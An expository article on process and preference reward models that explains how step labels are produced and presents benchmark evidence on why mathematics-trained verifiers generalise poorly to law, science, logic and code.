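# Why reward models trained on one domain fail on others, and what diverse data and adaptive weighting do about it

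## How a process reward model scores a chain of reasoning

A reward model takes a question and a language model's answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers or to train the language model further. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey, notes that reward models are also called verifiers. Most reward models that score reasoning step by step were trained on mathematics problems, and they are useful there. In a legal argument, one step might state a rule of contract law and the next apply it to the facts. Whether such a model can still separate good arguments from bad ones in law depends on what its scores measure and how it learned to produce them.

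A domain is a subject or task type from which questions come, such as law or mathematics. A process reward model scores a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer.

Three kinds of reward model matter for what follows. Chat assistants usually rely on a preference reward model. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose one, and the model learns to give the chosen response the higher score. The usual training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

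$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Scoring 2 points higher than another response corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so no particular preference score means "correct".

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes two further types of reward model for problems with a known answer. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a whole solution one score, and its training labels record only whether the final answer was right. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) applied this method to models of the GPT-3 family by sampling many solutions, scoring each one, and outputting the highest-ranked. The labels are very easy to produce when a program can compare an answer with the answer key, but they mark a solution as good even if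 it reached the right answer through a faulty step. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts looked for the first error in 3,400 machine-written solutions. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 51.8% did on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step in a chain of reasoning separately. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes a chain of *k* steps and returns *k* numbers between 0 and 1, each a score for the correctness of one step.

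### Training on marked steps

To train a PRM, developers first split each solution into steps. Most split at blank lines, but this is a crude method. Zheng and colleagues found that some language models start a new paragraph after every half-finished thought, while others put several inferences in one paragraph. They had another language model redo the paragraph breaks before any expert saw the solutions.

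Each step then gets a step label, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The PRM reads the question and the solution up to the end of step *t*, and outputs a score for that step. Training pushes the score towards the label by means of cross-entropy, a loss that grows steeply when the model is confident and wrong. For a single solution, the loss as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, write it comes to

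$$L = -\frac{1}{T'} \sum_{t=1}^{T'} \left[ z_t \log f(x_{1:t}) + (1 - z_t) \log\left(1 - f(x_{1:t})\right) \right]$$

where $x_{1:t}$ is the question with the first *t* steps, $f$ is the PRM's score, $z_t$ is the step label, and $T'$ is the position of the first wrong step, or of the last step if none is wrong. The full training loss is the average over all solutions.

If the third step of a five-step solution is wrong, the first three steps are labeled 1, 1 and 0, and steps four and five don't count toward the loss. If the PRM gives the three steps 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the loss is about 0.23. If it gives the third step 0.9 instead, the loss rises to about 0.88, most of it from that step.

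Stopping at the first error avoids having to judge the steps after it, whose status Zheng and colleagues call ambiguous. If a solution computes *x* = 2 where the value is 3, and then does valid algebra with the 2, there is no good answer to whether the later steps are correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) also gives a practical reason. When the final answer can't be looked up, a person checking whether a solution is sound has to find its first mistake anyway, so recording where that mistake is takes no extra work.

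In practice the PRM is an ordinary language model with a small change. Zeng and colleagues place a marker after each step and compare the model's probabilities for a plus sign and a minus sign at that point. (Other designs write out a critique first and then a verdict.)

### Where the step labels come from

The loss formula is the same in every subject. The labels are the hard part, and there are three main ways to get them.

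**Human marking** is the oldest way to label reasoning steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in solutions to GSM8K problems. After cleaning, they had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. They used only one dataset because recruiting people qualified to judge reasoning has a large up-front cost.

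Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected step labels on a much larger scale for PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and, in the main phase of the project, stopped at the first negative one. To join that phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers' marks on at least 75% of a 30-question test. The team mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the PRM had certainly missed a mistake in those. As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer, although 73.1% of the steps are correct.

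Expert labels are good but still quite noisy. The annotators for *ProcessBench* had doctoral-level mathematical training, yet they hesitated so often that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution, and a fourth and fifth joined if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions that never received three matching verdicts. Zeng and colleagues put the accuracy of PRM800K at around 80%, a rough figure from an online discussion of the dataset.

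**Monte Carlo labelling** replaces human labellers with repeated sampling. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) defines a good step as one that can still lead to the right answer. To label a step, a language model continues the solution from there several times, and a program checks each final answer against the answer key. If three of eight continuations are correct, the soft label is 3/8 and the hard label is 1, because at least one succeeded. *Math-Shepherd* used eight continuations per step to label around 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, and trained its reward model on the hard labels.

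This method requires a lot of computation. At five steps per solution, a dataset of that size takes more than 17 million continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a way to reduce this number, introduced by an earlier system called OmegaPRM. Training needs only the first error, so a binary search can find it. The search tests the middle step, then moves later in the solution if the right answer is still reachable from there and earlier if it is not. A sixteen-step solution then needs about four tests.

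The typical error in Monte Carlo labels comes from how they are defined, so more computation can't remove it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that these labels measure future success, whereas a PRM is supposed to judge the current step. A capable model can reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and it can fail to finish a hard problem after a good one. When Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps by hand (all from grade-school problems, the easiest case), hard labels from four continuations were right 86% of the time. Accuracy fell as they added continuations, because more attempts make it likelier that one will succeed from a bad step.

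**Auto-labelling** uses a strong language model to label the steps. Zeng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a question, the correct answer, a solution in numbered steps, and definitions of good, acceptable and bad steps, and asked it to find the first bad step. One call labels a whole solution, and the method works in any subject the labelling model knows, but that model's mistakes carry over to the PRM. The team checked 90 labelled solutions by hand and agreed with 83% of the "all correct" verdicts and 70% of the "contains an error" verdicts. With a simpler prompt that left out both the definitions and the correct answer, agreement with the "all correct" verdicts fell to 7%. Because the test removed both together, it cannot show which mattered more, but it suggests that auto-labelling does not remove the need for answer keys.

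Zhang and colleagues compared the three sources by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each and testing it on *ProcessBench*. They measured performance with F1, which combines accuracy on solutions with errors and accuracy on solutions without them, and has a maximum of 100.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
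| Human marking (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Auto-labelling | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Monte Carlo labelling | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |

The lower two rows use the same questions and solutions, so the gap between them comes from the labels. The human row uses different problems and solutions, so it is a less direct comparison. Monte Carlo labels do best on easy problems and very poorly on hard ones, as expected if they depend on the continuing model's ability to finish the solution. Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where Monte Carlo labelling and the auto-labeller agreed on the location of the error. This left about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did about as well as one trained on the full auto-labelled set.

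Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite ranking, with their automatic labels ahead of PRM800K on MATH, but they measured how often the PRM picks a solution with the right final answer. On that kind of test, Zhang and colleagues also found Monte Carlo labels slightly ahead, at 65.9% against 64.9% for human labels. A PRM can be good at picking solutions with correct answers but poor at locating errors in the reasoning.

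There is less evidence on label quality outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for question answering with a search engine, using labels from the language model QwQ-32B. The research team marked 50 solutions and agreed with 84% of the labels. A second audit, by a frontier language model, measured agreement for each type of step. Agreement was very high on answers (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and close to chance on steps of pure reasoning (0.12). Pure reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but they would make up most of a legal argument. In software testing, where running the code gives a definite result, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses Monte Carlo labels, and human reviewers changed 46 of the 450 step labels they checked.

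The ease of labelling largely explains why the field began in mathematics. Every answer in GSM8K is a whole number, so a program can check it by comparing two strings. That made ORM labels very easy to produce and Monte Carlo labelling possible, and reference answers also helped human markers label more consistently. Once PRM800K and *Math-Shepherd* were public, others built on them. Zeng and colleagues report that all the open mathematics PRMs they tested were trained on data derived from two problem sets, GSM8K and MATH. Lightman and colleagues had written that nobody knew how far their results would generalise beyond mathematics.

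Getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human work is still the central challenge for PRMs, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). Some newer methods depend even more on mathematics. *LeanPRM* (2026), for example, bases its labels on Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and contract law has no comparable tool. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses no answer key. It has a model verify each step several times independently and combines the verdicts into a label.

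### From step scores to a chosen answer

A trained PRM scores each step of a solution, but choosing between solutions requires a single score for each solution. A common choice is the minimum step score, on the view that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step. A solution whose steps score 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.85 therefore gets 0.2.

In the usual test, a language model writes *N* solutions to the same question, and one of three rules selects the final answer. Majority voting takes the most frequent answer. It uses no reward model, so it is the baseline a PRM has to beat. Weighted majority voting adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and takes the answer with the largest total. Best-of-*N* takes the answer of the highest-scoring solution.

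Suppose five solutions to a multiple-choice question end in A, A, A, B and B, with PRM scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. Majority voting picks A by three votes to two. Under weighted voting, A gets 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7 and B gets 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, so B wins. Best-of-*N* also picks B, because the fourth solution has the highest score, 0.9. If B is correct, both methods that use the PRM's scores answer the question correctly, while majority voting gets it wrong.

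Both voting rules work only when a program can match the answers, a limit that Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. They can be used for multiple-choice law questions, but no two of five free-form legal memos will be worded alike, so only best-of-*N* still applies to them.

The rules also behave differently when the scores carry no information. If all five solutions score 0.5, weighted voting returns A by 1.5 to 1.0, as majority voting does. With random scores, best-of-*N* picks one of the five solutions at random, so it returns the majority's answer only three times in five. A PRM that can't judge solutions in a subject will therefore tend to look harmless under weighted voting, with results close to the majority-voting baseline, but can fall well below that baseline under best-of-*N*.

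## What happens when a mathematics-trained model judges other subjects

A PRM scores every step of any text it receives, whether or not its training covered the subject. To test how useful those scores are outside mathematics, Zeng and colleagues took questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 categories. They drew 150 at random from each category and removed 41 duplicates, which left 2,059 questions, including 127 in biology and 145 in law. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, wrote 128 solutions to each question. The main comparison was between weighted and plain majority voting, for which the researchers used 16 solutions per question and scored each solution by its lowest step score.

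The paper focuses mostly on two PRMs, both with around 7 billion parameters and trained only on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K (Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM in the paper's tables) learned from PRM800K's human labels, and the *Math-Shepherd* PRM learned from Monte Carlo labels.

| Subject | Majority voting, % correct | Gain with the Qwen PRM, points | Gain with Math-Shepherd, points |
|---|---|---|---|
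| Mathematics | 62.40 | +4.80 | +1.73 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +3.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +1.46 |
| Business | 61.34 | +1.68 | +0.87 |
| Engineering | 51.67 | +1.46 | −0.60 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | +0.67 | −0.13 |
| Other | 55.53 | +0.54 | −0.06 |
| Economics | 62.00 | +0.53 | +0.33 |
| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +1.31 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | −0.13 |
| Computer science | 55.80 | +0.33 | +0.27 |
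| Biology | 75.38 | +0.31 | 0.00 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.20 | +0.67 |
| Health | 63.36 | +0.14 | +0.57 |

With about 150 questions per subject, one question is worth about 0.7 points. The Qwen PRM's gain in mathematics therefore comes to about seven questions, and its gain in chemistry to three. In law and philosophy it gained half a question each, and in history a third of one. (Fractions are possible because the figures appear to average several draws of 16 solutions from the 128.)

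Differences this small can easily be due to luck. If weighting the votes changed the outcome on nine questions in a subject at random, the net result would typically be within three questions, or two points, of zero. By that standard, the mathematics gain is probably real. The chemistry gain alone could be chance, and the figures for law and history are almost uninformative individually. The paper's abstract gives the Qwen PRM's gain in law as 1.3 points, but the tables show 0.35 for that model and 1.31 for Math-Shepherd.

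Pooling the subjects gives a more reliable estimate. The five mathematics PRMs that Zeng and colleagues report on gained 1.67 to 4.80 points in mathematics, but only 0.10 to 0.86 points across the nine categories furthest from it. The Qwen PRM's pooled gain across those nine was 0.40 points, or about five questions in 1,309.

On the same law questions, a PRM that the team trained on many subjects gained 7.93 points, so a shortage of correct solutions does not explain the small gains. The pattern was similar when a much larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote the solutions.

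### What a scorer with no information would do

Weighted voting stays close to majority voting even when the scores mean nothing, and a short calculation shows how close. Call a scorer uninformative in a subject if its scores there have nothing to do with whether a solution is right. Suppose its scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that answer A has $n_A$ votes and answer B has $n_B$. The lead of A over B in the weighted count is then roughly

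$$(n_A - n_B)\,\mu \;\pm\; \sigma\sqrt{n_A + n_B}$$

The first term is the ordinary majority, scaled by a constant. The second is random error.

If 16 solutions split nine to seven between two answers and the mean score is 0.5, the majority answer's total score should lead by 1.0 on average. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of that lead is 0.4, and the majority answer wins more than 99% of the time. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lead's standard deviation is about 1.15, and the minority answer wins about one time in five. With a split of twelve to four, scores this random almost never overturn the majority. An uninformative scorer therefore changes the result only in close votes, where the majority answer is least reliable, so accuracy barely changes.

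Best-of-*N* lacks this protection because it then picks a solution at random, so a larger *N* does not help. If the generator answers a question correctly 40% of the time and scatters its errors over several wrong answers, majority voting over 16 solutions will usually be right, while a random pick will be right 40% of the time.

The MMLU-Pro results fit this account. Zeng and colleagues found that under weighted voting, the mathematics PRMs converged to the majority-voting baseline in subjects far from mathematics. Under best-of-*N*, the same PRMs did not beat majority voting in those subjects, or in chemistry, physics, engineering and computer science taken together.

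The Qwen PRM, however, gained a little in all nine distant categories. An uninformative scorer would lose about as often as it gained, and would gain in all nine only about once in 500 tries. Math-Shepherd's results look more like chance, with five gains, three losses and one tie. The Qwen PRM probably carries some information about arguments in law or history, but too little to be useful in practice.

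### Finding errors in science and logic

Choosing between answers is an indirect test of a model meant to judge steps. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested step judgments directly. The researchers collected 3,595 solutions by 15 language models to problems in physics, chemistry, biology, computer science and five kinds of logical reasoning. The science problems came from MMLU-Pro. Three annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or marked the whole solution correct, and the researchers discarded cases without a majority verdict. As in *ProcessBench*, the measure is F1.

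Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a stronger successor to the Qwen PRM used in the MMLU-Pro test, scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench* but averaged 26.5 on the science and logic problems in *LSR-Ben*. Part of this drop is due to longer solutions rather than the change of subject. Solutions in *LSR-Ben* average 13.7 steps, compared with 7.1 in *ProcessBench*, which makes the first error harder to locate. General language models also did worse on *LSR-Ben*.

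Comparing models that are equally good at mathematics helps to separate the two effects. Without extended thinking, GPT-5.5 scored 72.7 on *ProcessBench*, slightly below the PRM, but 50.1 on *LSR-Ben*, almost twice the PRM's score. The open model Kimi-K2 scored 75.2 and 49.1. The PRM fell by 47 points, about twice as much as these models, so longer solutions don't explain its whole fall. About half of it is specific to the PRM.

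The PRMs also tended to miss errors rather than flag correct steps. The 72-billion-parameter version of the same model missed the first error in 56.7% of faulty solutions and flagged an earlier, correct step in only 16.6%. It missed 72.5% of the errors that came from wrong background knowledge. A PRM that misses most faulty steps will give right and wrong solutions similar scores, so weighted voting will return the majority answer.

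### A contrary result in code

Code gives a much more favourable picture. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming problems, both starting from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Three open language models from 2024 then wrote programs for four coding benchmarks, and each PRM picked one program by best-of-*N*. *N* was 8 for two of the generators and 4 for the third. These are the results for the smallest generator, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, in percent of problems solved:

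| Selection method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single program, no selection | 81.1 | 72.2 | 14.2 | 49.0 |
| Majority voting over 8 | 81.5 | 73.7 | 15.6 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics PRM, best of 8 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 |
| Code PRM, best of 8 | 84.2 | 78.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 |

The top row is the level that an uninformative scorer would reach. On LiveCodeBench, the mathematics PRM raised the result from 14.2 to 22.6, so its scores carried information about code. Across all three generators and four benchmarks, the mathematics PRM beat the code PRM in eight of twelve comparisons, tied in two and lost in two.

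The mathematics PRM's advantage over majority voting shrank as the generators improved. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it was 4.7 points with the 7B generator, 2.4 with its 32B version, and 1.1 with QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained for long reasoning. With QwQ on BigCodeBench, the PRM scored 54.2, compared with the 54.3 expected from picking a program at random.

Matching the code PRM is also weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the code PRM's mediocre results may be due to poor labels. Chen and colleagues built the mathematics data from PRM800K and *Math-Shepherd*, and kept only the steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. For the code data, they describe a language model writing and labelling the solutions, with no such check. The comparison with a single program is stronger evidence because it does not depend on the quality of the code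 PRM.

### Why code and law come out differently

The obvious explanation is that code resembles mathematics. Both consist of short formal steps that either work or don't, and a reader can often check them without outside facts. The MMLU-Pro results partly support this, since the largest gains after mathematics were in physics and chemistry. But in computer science the Qwen PRM gained only 0.33 points, less than in law, and none of the five mathematics PRMs gained more than 1.13. However, answering a multiple-choice question about computer science is a different task from writing a program. The similarity of the reasoning steps seems to be what matters, and the name of the subject is only a rough guide to that. Chen and colleagues also favour this explanation, citing a gradient-based comparison of solutions in the two domains.

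The PRM in the code test was also about ten times larger than the one in the MMLU-Pro test (72 billion parameters versus about 7 billion). Chen and colleagues compared PRM sizes only on mathematics problems, where larger models did better but with diminishing returns. Sun and colleagues also compared sizes on other subjects. Going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by 4.8 points on *ProcessBench* and 10.9 points on *LSR-Ben*. The increase was largest in computer science, from 20.1 to 46.2, and much smaller in biology, from 22.9 to 33.6.

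Size therefore probably accounts for some of the success in code, but it does not close the gap. The larger PRM averaged 37.4 in science and logic, less than half its mathematics score. Greater size also does not always help outside mathematics. ReasonEval, another mathematics PRM, scored 17.5 on *LSR-Ben* with 7 billion parameters and 16.6 with 34 billion, although the larger version scored 11 points higher in mathematics.

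Better labels are a less convincing explanation. In the MMLU-Pro test, the Qwen PRM, trained on human labels, gained almost three times as much in mathematics as Math-Shepherd, trained on Monte Carlo labels. Across the nine distant categories, Math-Shepherd gained slightly more, 0.45 points compared with 0.40. The two PRMs started from different language models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, but nothing in it suggests that cleaner mathematics labels help with history or law. Chen and colleagues showed that their filtered labels helped on mathematics problems, but did not separately test the labels' effect on code.

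The starting language model may matter more. Zeng and colleagues also trained a PRM on PRM800K from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, whereas the Qwen PRM started from a model specialised in mathematics. The Llama version gained less in mathematics (3.00 points against 4.80) but about twice as much in the distant categories (0.86 against 0.40). The latter difference amounts to only six questions, so it is weak evidence at best. It is consistent with the code result, because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was also general.

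The two studies are harder to compare because their selection rules and baselines differ. Majority voting is a strong baseline on multiple-choice questions, because correct solutions all end in the same letter. Two correct programs seldom match word for word, and on LiveCodeBench voting added only 1.4 points to the accuracy of a single program. A PRM with the same skill would therefore show a larger gain on code than on law. This can't fully explain the difference in results, though, because the mathematics PRMs in the MMLU-Pro test beat majority voting on mathematics questions with the same multiple-choice format.

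### From school problems to olympiads

A PRM may also have to judge mathematics problems unlike those it was trained on. *ProcessBench* includes problems from GSM8K and MATH, which supplied the training problems for most open PRMs, and from two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The F1 scores in the table come from Zheng and colleagues, except those for the two newest PRMs, which come from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

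| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| o1-mini (general model, prompted) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

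Every model in the table does worse on olympiad problems than on school problems, but the size of the drop varies widely. Skywork-PRM-7B, one of the best open PRMs on GSM8K when Zheng and colleagues released their benchmark in December 2024, scored 50 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. Some of that drop may come from the cutoff below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng and colleagues had to choose one because Skywork's PRM outputs raw scores. They chose the cutoff that worked best on GSM8K and kept it for the harder sets, where a different one might have done better.

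The way training data is labeled clearly affects how a PRM handles this kind of shift. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* compares two PRMs built on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The one trained on the human labels of PRM800K scored 34.2 on OlympiadBench, and the one trained on the Monte Carlo labels of *Math-Shepherd* scored 9.8. Monte Carlo labels are weakest on hard problems, where many right answers come from faulty steps.

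The four sets differ in their similarity to the training problems as well as in difficulty. PRM800K consists of MATH problems, and the small PRM trained on it scored 55.3 on MATH but only 34.0 on the much easier GSM8K. The small PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*, whose data includes GSM8K problems, scored 48.9 on GSM8K. A small model can apparently do worse on problems unlike those it was trained on, even when they are easier. The 7-billion-parameter PRM in the table, which also learned from PRM800K, did not have this weakness.

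Newer PRMs have narrowed the gap. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B loses 16 points from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, while the PRM800K model of the same size loses 24. Progress has since been slow. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM dates from early 2025, and it still had the best overall *ProcessBench* result in the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), though that paper's new method beat it on the MATH subset.

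The best general language models find errors more reliably than the mathematics-trained PRMs. In the table, o1-mini beats both versions of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on all four problem sets. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-flash with extended thinking averaged 80.1 and 84.4 on *ProcessBench*, against 78.3 for the 72-billion-parameter PRM. The two models' lead was far larger in science and logic, where they scored 58.9 and 64.4 against the PRM's 37.4.

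### Preference reward models and different tastes

Preference reward models face a related problem because they learn from comparisons made by people who don't all want the same thing. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether these models can adjust their ranking when the user's request changes.

Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items contains four responses to one task, written by language models in styles that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt that makes that response the best fit, plus two paraphrases of the prompt. In an item about the meaning of "armed robbery", a request for a precise legal definition calls for the short, formal response, while a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers calls for the long, casual one. A reward model that always prefers the same style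 can be right for only one of the four requests.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and scoring methods. The best accuracy was 69.97% in pairwise comparisons, where guessing gives 50%, and 49.27% in ranking the right response above all three others, where guessing gives 25%.

The best pairwise score came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general language model that ranked all four responses at once, did best on the harder task, but the Skywork model was only 0.11 points behind. The Skywork model was also far more stable, so size alone evidently does not solve this problem. It gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a request 58% of the time, against 16% for Qwen3-235B.

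*RMGAP* is narrower than the tests on law or biology. It varies style while keeping the subject of each item the same, so a low score shows that a reward model is inflexible about style, not that it lacks knowledge of a field. Language models also wrote all of the responses and tailored prompts, and people's real requests may differ from those prompts.

That distinction matters most for the benchmark's reasoning items, which are mathematics and coding tasks. The Skywork model did worst on them, scoring 42% on the four-way task compared with 56% for general chat. Zhou and Li had checked the mathematics and code for correctness, so the low score does not mean the model failed to spot mistakes. They suggest that derivations and explanations of code allow little variation in style, which makes the responses hard to tell apart.

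## What the model picks up from its training domain

When a mathematics-trained PRM scores a legal argument, the subject differs from its training data, and the argument often comes from a different language model than the training solutions did. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning*, treat these as separate problems. They call a change in the questions "question OOD" and a change in the style of the reasoning steps "step OOD", where OOD (out of distribution) means unlike the training data.

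In the MMLU-Pro test of mathematics PRMs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions in all 14 subject categories. The PRMs gained several points in mathematics and almost nothing in history, and an unfamiliar author can't easily explain that difference because the same model wrote both sets of solutions.

### Missing knowledge

A reader can check some steps from the text alone, such as going from 3*x* = 12 to *x* = 4. Checking a claim that a contract for the sale of land must be in writing requires knowing the legal rule, and a PRM that never learned it can only judge whether the sentence sounds plausible.

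Much of this knowledge has to come from the language model the PRM started from. Zeng and colleagues compared two starting points, the general model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They trained a PRM from each on PRM800K, then trained both further on the same labelled solutions from all MMLU-Pro subjects. The Llama version did better, and Zeng and colleagues concluded that limited general knowledge had kept the Qwen version from making full use of the new data.

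However, the Llama version was also ahead in mathematics, where general knowledge should matter least. This may be partly because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote both the training and the test solutions, so the Llama-based PRM was scoring text from its own base model. That can't be the whole explanation either, because among the PRMs trained only on mathematics, the Qwen-based one had the larger gain in mathematics on the same Llama-written solutions.

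Two more comparisons point to the base model. Zeng and colleagues trained another PRM on the multi-subject data directly from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without first training it on the mathematics labels in PRM800K. It did worse in mathematics but about as well in the other subjects, so the mathematics labels had contributed little to judging law or biology. A version built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained less from the same data than the 8-billion-parameter one. This may be because smaller models store fewer facts, but they are also weaker in other ways.

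The most direct evidence comes from the *LSR-Ben* test, where the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math-PRM missed a larger share of the errors caused by wrong background knowledge than of errors in general.

A PRM built on a strong general model can still work when the subject changes slightly. Lightman and colleagues built their large PRM on the base model of GPT-4 and tested it on 224 questions from recent physics, chemistry and calculus exams and mathematics competitions. It beat both majority voting and an ORM at choosing among 100 solutions per question. These questions involve a lot of calculation, though, so they are much closer to the training problems than law is.

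### A preference for familiar patterns

A PRM might also give higher scores to solutions that resemble its training examples, regardless of their content. Chen and colleagues looked for this preference in their code experiment, where a PRM trained on mathematics was used to select programs. They needed a way to compare the reasoning in mathematics solutions and programs, which share few words.

Their measure uses the internal weights of a reference language model. For each weight $\theta_i$ and each response $s$, they calculate

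$$A_i(s) = \left| \theta_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(s)}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

where $F$ is the reference model's output. This is roughly how much the output would change if the weight were set to zero, so a large value marks a weight that matters for that response. The values for all the weights form a long vector. Two responses count as similar if their vectors point in similar directions, and the similarity of two sets of responses combines the figures for all pairs.

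The similarity between Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct's mathematics and code responses was 26.75 without selection. It rose to 29.07 when the PRM selected only the mathematics responses, 29.42 when it selected only the code responses, and 30.95 when it selected both. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the PRM picks out similar patterns in the two domains.

The gap of 4.2 is hard to interpret. It comes from one generator and is reported without a margin of error. Every entry in the vectors is an absolute value, so even unrelated responses get a positive similarity, and it is unclear what would count as a large difference.

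A bigger problem is that the PRM also selects correct answers more often. With this generator, it raised the share of solved HumanEval+ problems from 82.9% to 91.5%, and correct solutions may resemble each other more than wrong ones do. Showing a bias toward familiar responses would require comparing the selected responses with equally correct ones that the PRM passed over. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the PRM scores responses higher when they rethink earlier steps, but this could be either a bias toward a familiar style or a sensible reward for checking one's work.

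### Too many correct steps

Most steps in the training data are correct. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct even though most solutions are wrong, because a wrong solution usually contains several good steps before its first mistake. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that this imbalance toward correct steps makes PRMs give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, which they call overcrediting.

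The training loss explains how this could happen. If a PRM has no idea whether a step is right, its cross-entropy is lowest when it outputs the share of correct steps in the training data. Evidence about the step then moves the score up or down. For an ideal PRM with score $f$, and a share $p$ of correct steps in training,

$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

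With $p$ = 0.731, the odds start at 2.7 to 1 in favour of "correct". The score falls below 0.5 only if the evidence is at least 2.7 times as likely for a wrong step as for a correct one. In an unfamiliar subject, a PRM has little evidence, so its scores stay high. This fits the finding that mathematics PRMs mostly miss errors in science and logic rather than wrongly flagging correct steps.

On PRMBench, a benchmark of step judgments, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B correctly identified 95.4% of correct steps but only 30.7% of wrong ones. Linking this gap to the imbalance is partly an inference, because Agrawal and colleagues measured it in PRM800K, while this PRM was trained on filtered automatic labels.

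Accepting wrong solutions does more lasting damage than rejecting correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for best-of-*N* with a reward model that only accepts or rejects. If a share $p$ of solutions is correct, and the model accepts all of those and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones, accuracy for large *N* approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

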